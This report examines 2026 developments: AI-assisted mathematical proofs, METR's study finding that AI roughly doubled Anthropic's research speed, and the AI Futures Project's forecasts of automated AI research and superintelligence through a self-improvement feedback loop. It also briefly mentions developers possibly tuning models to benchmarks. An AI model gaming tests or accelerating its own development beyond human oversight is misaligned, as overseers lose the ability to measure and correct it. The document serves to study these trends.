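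The best-known of these results concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at numbers whose real part is 1/2. kwnorton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that OpenAI's "quasi-Riemann" result is weaker, showing only that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

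The difference matters for counting prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below *x*, and its error is at most roughly *x* raised to the power of the largest real part of any zero. For *x* = 10²⁴, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of around 10²¹, while Riemann's 1/2 allows about 10¹².

People were more involved in the quasi-Riemann work than in most of the release. OpenAI said it had departed from its usual procedure, and people edited one of the two manuscripts to make it readable. The mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said on 22 October that he believed the edited manuscript was correct. He thought it was too early to say whether it would help with the full Riemann hypothesis.

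### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next result overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts believed. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, in which you have a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false" and must find values that satisfy all of them. With *n* unknowns there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Better methods skip many of them, but under the hypothesis every method must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra unknowns would double that minimum.

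On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, along with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic released its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, the number of unknowns, so doubling the work takes more and more extra unknowns as problems get bigger. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

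Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests that people could understand and use the main idea. The result does not settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

This is better evidence about originality than most of the proofs. Most experts expected the opposite answer, so the models were not filling in the details of an argument that experts already expected to work. The objection that Claude only found a new use for existing concepts applies equally to most algorithms that people invent.

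### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof involved much more human guidance. According to Anthropic, an unreleased Claude model tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but found a smaller result about the zeta function. Alpöge and Claude then spent about six weeks on the successful attempt. His timeline starts with an AI-produced result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so OpenAI's result was helping a researcher at another company within weeks.

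Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. His proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X* links, or a million if *X* is a trillion. Alpöge wrote that Claude made dozens of contributions as surprising as this one, and that near the end it "far outpaced" him.

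Alpöge was an unusually good guide. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and had wanted to prove the hypothesis since childhood. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Outsiders can't tell how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because he has not published his prompts or his computing budget. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

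The checking was much more open. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests whether each step follows logically from earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, so the reviewers compared Alpöge's theorem with the accepted formulation of the hypothesis, confirmed that he had added no unproved assumptions, and compiled all 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

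On the day of the announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, a person could prove the hypothesis without AI, and the most remarkable thing about Alpöge and Claude's proof will be that it took six weeks.

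### How wrong the forecasts were

A week before the announcement, the central forecast on Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. Some people were more accurate. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that a proof would appear by the end of 2026.

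Forecasters had seen the quasi-Riemann result and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and they still expected to wait about nine years. They may have treated each result as an exception, or assumed that a more famous problem would be correspondingly harder. Tao had done better on the broader question of how AI would change mathematics. In December 2025, he told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and that a few of the solved ones might be high-profile. That was roughly right, though he was wrong by 24 years about the most famous problem in mathematics.

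After the proof, forecasters may have overcorrected. On one prediction market, the probability that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

Nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof contains the new mathematics that Tao expected. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "don't know what the proof is". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* also quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. He said people had toyed with these ideas but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof used "completely different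 ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory and how much was existing technique.

If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept that Claude introduced, the claim that models only recombine existing ideas is wrong. If every ingredient is familiar, the claim survives but matters much less, because recombination was enough to solve a problem that many experts thought needed a new theory. Recombination may then also be enough for AI to find better ways to build AI.

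One reply is that the problem was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, accepts this but thinks that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might be "easier than expected" too. That is a reasonable worry, but a mathematical argument can be checked without building anything, while a promising AI design may need an expensive training run to show whether it works.

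Mathematicians also want to know *why* a statement is true. After the announcement, Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof and compared the method to strip-mining, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. If "originating ideas" means building theories that other people can use, the Riemann proof does not yet qualify, though that could change as people work through the code.

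### Wang's claim that intelligence is no longer the obstacle

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a much broader conclusion from the proof. According to Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), he wrote that models already have enough intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field. He argued that they still lack specialist know-how in each field, "plumbing" (infrastructure) and experimentation.

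Wang's argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. Those problems demand more raw ability than most office work, yet o3 could not do most office jobs. Wang concluded that it lacked knowledge, context and practical skills. Over the next two years, companies worked on those weaknesses, and models became much better at coding, cybersecurity and acting as agents. He expects the same to happen again from a higher starting point. He says most researchers would agree that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be clever enough to automate it.

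The weak step is the assumption that difficulty for people is a good guide to difficulty for AI. Calculators were better than any human at arithmetic long before computers could recognise a cat. Wang's examples of progress in coding and cybersecurity also don't show how far mathematical skill carries over, because programs can check much of the work in those fields.

His list of remaining gaps is closer to the sceptics' than it sounds. The "know-how" that he says models lack is close to what Patel's video editors pick up on the job. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to acquire such skills efficiently, so he could accept Wang's description of the gap but reject the claim that it has nothing to do with intelligence. In practice, companies may be able to supply the know-how one field at a time, as they did with coding, or they may need a model that can acquire it alone. The need for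 "experimentation" could also cause a long delay in fields such as medicine.

### How far the skill carries over

Proofs give developers automatic feedback for training, and failed attempts at them do little harm. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about ten of every eleven problems, but nobody had to use the failed attempts. A manager who gave bad instructions that often would soon be fired, even if the other instructions were brilliant.

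Eliezer Yudkowsky, another long-standing critic of efforts to build superintelligence, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He includes improving AI itself, and METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is most relevant to that point. Understanding AI suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Patel's judgement that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor is consistent with this.

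The Riemann proof offers a closer comparison, because the subject and the model stay the same and only the availability of a checker changes. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether an explanation is clear. Claude helped to produce a valid proof and then failed to explain it. Alpöge described Claude's written version as more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the page count may not be reliable. Still, he released only the code and intends to write the argument up properly himself.

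This is only one case, and anyone would find a very long proof hard to explain. Specialists could study the 199-page paper that OpenAI's model wrote on its quasi-Riemann proof, though researchers have complained that AI explains its arguments badly. AI's explanations have therefore improved along with its proofs, but apparently more slowly.

Choosing a strategy is another skill that no program can check. Tao said in March that judging whether a strategy or conjecture is promising still takes human experts and "the test of time". Alpöge's choice of the overall approach to the Riemann hypothesis supports Tao's view. Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT is evidence against it, because the model had to find a promising approach without help. However, the model did have a well-defined question, and people had posed both questions long before.

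A company could measure more directly whether practice on proofs improves other work. It could train two copies of a model, give only one extra practice on proofs, and ask experts to grade legal advice or business plans from both without knowing which copy wrote them. If the extra practice helped, the proofs of 2026 would be evidence of rapid progress in much of the economy; otherwise, they would mainly be evidence about mathematics and similar fields.

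### Which versions of the breakthrough claim survive

The LEAP panellists who said that AI needed an entirely new architecture to solve a Millennium Prize Problem appear to have been wrong. They could reply that the models behind these results are unreleased and may contain some new method. That would support only the narrower claim that scaling alone is not enough, because the companies would still have found the method through their existing research, within about a year of the forecast. Tao's "beyond current AI" also appears to have been wrong, because Alpöge and Claude were probably already working on the proof when he said it.

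The claim that models can't originate ideas now needs a more exact definition of "original idea". The claim is false if the definition includes finding an algorithm that most experts thought impossible, but still open if only a new concept or theory counts.

The results are very little evidence against the claim that AI must learn on the job before it can replace most workers, since proving a theorem doesn't test that ability. They are also weak evidence against LeCun's view of engineering and other physical work. They are no evidence against the claim that AI lacks an essential but unspecified ingredient.

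Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics deny that AI will do something, then say that nobody ever denied it and choose a new test. That criticism is fair to anyone who named the Millennium Prize Problems as the test and now dismisses the result, but not to Patel or Sutskever, who had already accepted that models could do very well on hard, well-defined problems while lacking something else.

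## METR's study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, a missing discovery could come sooner than the field's history suggests. Kokotajlo and Amodei expect this, and Patel cited early signs of it when he moved his date for superintelligence to 2030. The best public evidence of how much AI has sped up AI research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, at least on well-defined tasks, and that AI was probably the main reason.

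### What METR could see

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies give it free access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

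From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's private data and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, and records of how much more efficient the company's methods had become. They also saw staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

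In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts, which they did. Readers can therefore follow the argument that progress has sped up but can check very little of the argument that AI caused it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

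Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

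### How to measure the speed of progress

METR's main public figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed. The index solves a practical problem. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so anyone who wants to compare models from different years has to combine many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's index does this by assuming that

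expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. For example, take a benchmark with *D* = 0 and *a* = 1. A model with an ability of 3 should score 95% on it and a model with an ability of 4 should score 98%, so it hardly separates them. On a harder benchmark with *D* = 3, the same two models should score 50% and 73%.

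Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, on which its team members disagreed, is that progress has been roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

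*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. One explanation for the drop is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, and some of its speed came from doing things they had already done. METR also suggested that rivals might have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

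| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier published estimate | 1.7 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

Toby Ord, the philosopher who derived the Lindy formula, also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls his objection the strongest she has seen. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much bigger run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year (an invented figure) and rose 19 in the past year. The pace could now be 19 points a year, or it could equally be 14, with a one-off 5 points from Mythos. Both readings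 fit the past year, but progress over the next year would be much slower under the second.

METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow *faster*, but this doesn't quite refute Ord, because a company's computing power can grow steadily on average while the company uses it unevenly, with one very large run after several modest ones. The models that came after Mythos are better evidence against his view. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased ones rule that out. Three models over a few months are a small sample, though, and Ord also thinks progress is speeding up. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That may well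 be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to weigh the two sides.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

A bigger limitation is that the index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it could overstate progress on messier work that nobody can grade automatically. It might also understate progress. METR found that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster in the year AI solved Millennium Prize Problems, and a benchmark with fixed questions can't measure a model's ability to answer much harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded from evaluations of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

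### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI-attributable acceleration (the speedup from AI's help alone) is about 1.7 times. With METR's lower or upper figure for total acceleration, 1.3 or 3, the result is about 1.2 or 2.6 times.

The published case for the 80% is based partly on timing. Progress sped up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. One researcher told METR that promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR thinks other causes also played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes, and says METR thinks these could have started the acceleration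 but can't explain why it has lasted.

That last step is weaker than it looks when applied to breakthroughs. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures of AI progress it examined, and it seemed to come from the invention of reasoning models. These models performed better immediately, and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single invention can therefore speed up progress for a long time, presumably because it gives researchers many new things to improve. METR may have had good reasons for ruling this out at Anthropic, but if so, they are in the parts that readers can't see.

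So far, AI has contributed almost entirely by assisting people at Anthropic, who choose what to do and use Claude to do it faster. METR concluded that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training, but METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power for training or experiments, or ideas for better algorithms. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it changed its mind several times as it received more detail. METR says it is not confident in its present view, and Anthropic cut the analysis behind it.

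### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and the question is hard to answer well even with time to think, because they have to imagine doing their present job without AI. They may also count work they would never have bothered to do by hand, such as an extra chart or a tenth version of an experiment, as if it were worth as much as the rest.

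Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean the company moves 12 times as fast. If AI did half of someone's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, that person would finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Colleagues reviewing the results and experiments waiting for chips would add further delays.

People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. AI tools are far better now. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial and thinks that programmers probably do save time, but the new data are only weak evidence of how much. One problem was that METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Another was that some programmers ran several agents at once, so nobody could say reliably how long each task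 had taken.

Earlier surveys at Anthropic had the same weakness. The Decoder reported one from March 2026, in which 130 employees gave a median estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from the company's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic thought that was somewhat high. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a different survey, published in Anthropic's February risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that if the gain were literally fourfold, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI. The post called that very unlikely.

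Records of code don't depend on self-report, but they can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic found that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day as they did before coding agents, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is questionable because AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five.

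### Why doubled progress may need tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the uncut report, thinks that a figure of around ten could be right after all. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

1. Progress has two sources. Companies train with more computing power, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI speeds up only the second, so the second has to more than double for the total to double. Cotra estimates that it must run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
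2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. After several months at the higher speed, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

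The first step is easy to reconstruct. If computing power contributes *c* to yearly progress and better methods contribute *s*, then doubling the total while *c* stays the same requires methods to contribute 2*c* + 2*s* − *c*, or *c* + 2*s*. That is 3 times their earlier contribution if methods and computing power used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if methods contributed twice as much.

Cotra describes the result as a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. She thinks no amount of hiring could have done the same, because large teams spend so much effort on coordination. Her estimate is close to the staff's 12, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the polls are poor evidence and her own figure depends heavily on the starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give a labour increase of about 3. The square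 root is also only a convenient assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds of progress on methods, a speed-up of 2 to 3 would take only about 3 to 5 times as much labour.

Cotra then asks what happens if better AI speeds up researchers even more, so that each improvement comes sooner than the last. She writes that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In her model, doubling progress again, to four times the old rate, would take roughly 30 to 49 times the original labour, about five times as much as the first doubling took. The productivity that staff reported doubled in a few months, and a little over two more doublings would supply that increase. So the extrapolation isn't absurd, but it depends on those reports being roughly right about growth and on experiments not becoming the main constraint.

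### How researchers responded

Several people who follow the field closely changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the study made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads, and projected that a model would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

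Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because he had already expected much the same. He was surprised that so many others were surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for months that things were moving fast. He thinks the published figures are only the part of its case that METR was allowed to make public, and he wants Congress to demand the rest.

Anthropic's own position changed within weeks. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, the company reported a speed-up of less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that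 it "may imminently meet" this standard. Rodriguez reports that a later filing for its share sale says it has now done so. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in such filings, so this claim deserves more weight than one in a blog post. But it is still the company's reading of its own evidence, and the news may excite investors as much as it alarms them.

### Whether conceptual discoveries come sooner

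None of this evidence directly measures how quickly anyone makes conceptual discoveries. The index rises when models do better on tests, whether the improvement came from a new idea or many small corrections. Progress on the index could double without shortening the wait for a method of continual learning.

How much AI speeds up such discoveries depends on how they happen. If researchers mostly find them by trying many half-formed ideas, quick and easy testing should help a lot. The researcher who spoke of giving Claude ten ideas at once was describing this way of working, and Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier also suggests that such testing would help. If a discovery mainly depends on someone thinking of the right question, faster coding helps much less. Alexander's median estimate of the wait for another advance as big as the transformer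 is nine years. If half of the work towards it went ten times faster from now on and the other half did not speed up, the wait would fall to about five years.

Some new methods also need a full-scale training run or months of practical use before anyone can tell whether they work, and extra labour can't shorten that wait.

Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT shows that AI can sometimes find an important idea without human input. Yet METR found no comparably important AI contribution to the training of Anthropic's own models, even though the company has a strong incentive to look for one. One plausible reason is that a computer can check a proof much faster than a company can test a new training method.

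Anthropic could clarify this better than anyone outside, because it has records, which METR saw, of how much progress came from particular staff members. If those records show that a few people supply most of the important ideas, and that Claude has not sped up those people's ideas, then the doubling is little help in predicting when a missing discovery will arrive. If the important ideas are also coming twice as fast, forecasts based on the old gaps between discoveries are already out of date.

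## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from 2025 to 2026

METR's study had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. The group has published its forecast dates and most of its reasoning since April 2025. It moved the dates later during 2025, mainly because it built a new model, and earlier during 2026, mainly because of new evidence.

### *AI 2027* and the milestones

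*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all its coding and develops into superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, who announced the scenario with him, ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard at the time. Scott Alexander, another author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

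The group's later forecasts use four milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is as good as top human experts, or better, at virtually all cognitive tasks.
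- Superintelligence (ASI) is as far above the best humans as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. This is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI set, but still far below the group's bar for superintelligence.

### How the medians moved

The dates below come from the AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), and the November post by Lifland and colleagues.

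| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | The first models, which Lifland thought might be too optimistic |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo: broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
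| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 | The new model, with adjustments |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding, especially on METR's time-horizon test |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | As above |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
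| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's | As above |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The April dates for TED-AI are approximate because the group said only that its forecasts had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Brendan Halstead joined as a forecaster in August with a median forecast of January 2029 for AC. In November he also thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027.

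Forecasts made before August aren't quite comparable with later ones. Until then, the group had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI development, and some members had assumed that the forecasts did not allow for this. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

Kokotajlo's recent changes are small compared with his earlier ones. In 2018, his median for AGI was around 2070. By November 2020, he gave even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, and his medians then stayed between 2027 and 2030 for five years. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060. He moved it to 2050 the next year after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and had moved it to 2031 by the time *AI 2027* came out.

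The group also compares its AI 2027 scenario with actual events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events it places in 2027 would happen from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, the estimate had risen to about 75%. Some qualitative predictions did worse. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen.

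The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was, by the group's own estimate, only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The group replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI valuable, but the scenario's dates depend on how much AI speeds up research.

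### The misreported slip to 2034

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had slipped by about seven years, from 2027 to 2034. The newspapers confused a most likely year with a median. They also mistook Lifland's settings, which were displayed on the model's website, for Kokotajlo's, as the AI Futures Project pointed out.

The 2034 date was also for a different milestone, superintelligence. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's outputs as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. Neither date was Lifland's own forecast, because he adjusts the model's outputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings.

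The same article attributed the change to obstacles such as power shortages and slow data-centre construction. The new model does allow for such limits, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the three-to-five-year delay in full coding automation came mainly from a modelling change, a more cautious estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

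*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still repeated the error in October 2026, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By then the group had published two updates with earlier forecast dates.

### From time horizons to automated coding

The December 2025 model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The forecaster estimates how fast the horizon is doubling and guesses how long the horizon must become before AI can replace a company's programmers.

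In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years of work to one, and his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and the best 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours. AC was therefore 10.4 doublings away and would arrive in autumn 2029, compared with 12 doublings and autumn 2031 on his old estimates.

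His actual medians were earlier because he did not expect the doubling time to stay constant. The group argues that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last (an invented figure). AC then arrives after about 27 months, in mid-2028, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

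That assumption can outweigh the rest of the calculation. If AC needed three years of work instead of one, a constant doubling time would add more than six months to the forecast, but the shrinking one adds only about two months. The group later called this one of the method's "huge weaknesses", along with the fact that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC.

The recent trend may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing and they can no longer increase it so quickly.

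### Effective compute, research taste and the feedback loop

Extending a trend over calendar time can't account for how progress would change if companies ran short of chips or if AI began to do the research. The forecasting model therefore ties AI's abilities to effective compute, the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable AI using the methods of a fixed earlier date.

The other important quantity is research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Coding ability lets a company run experiments sooner, and taste determines how much it learns from each. In August, the forecasters' median estimates were that the best human researcher has about four times the taste of a median one in this sense. The loop works as follows:

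1. More chips and better methods raise effective compute.
2. Higher effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste.
3. The company gets through more experiments and learns more from each.
4. Those experiments produce better methods, which raise effective compute again.

Two things slow the loop. Experiments need chips, so once AI writes code very quickly, further gains in coding speed make little difference. Good ideas also get harder to find. If AI doubles the research effort in the time it takes to make one advance, and the next advance needs 1.5 times as much effort, that advance takes three-quarters as long as the last. If it needs three times as much effort, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. If better research taste alone is enough to make advances come faster and faster, the group calls the result a "taste-only singularity."

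The simulations range from superintelligence arriving within months of SAR to the loop slowing down until more chips are available. In December 2025, with Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of AC. His own estimate was higher, at 60%, because the model omits the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and manufacturing.

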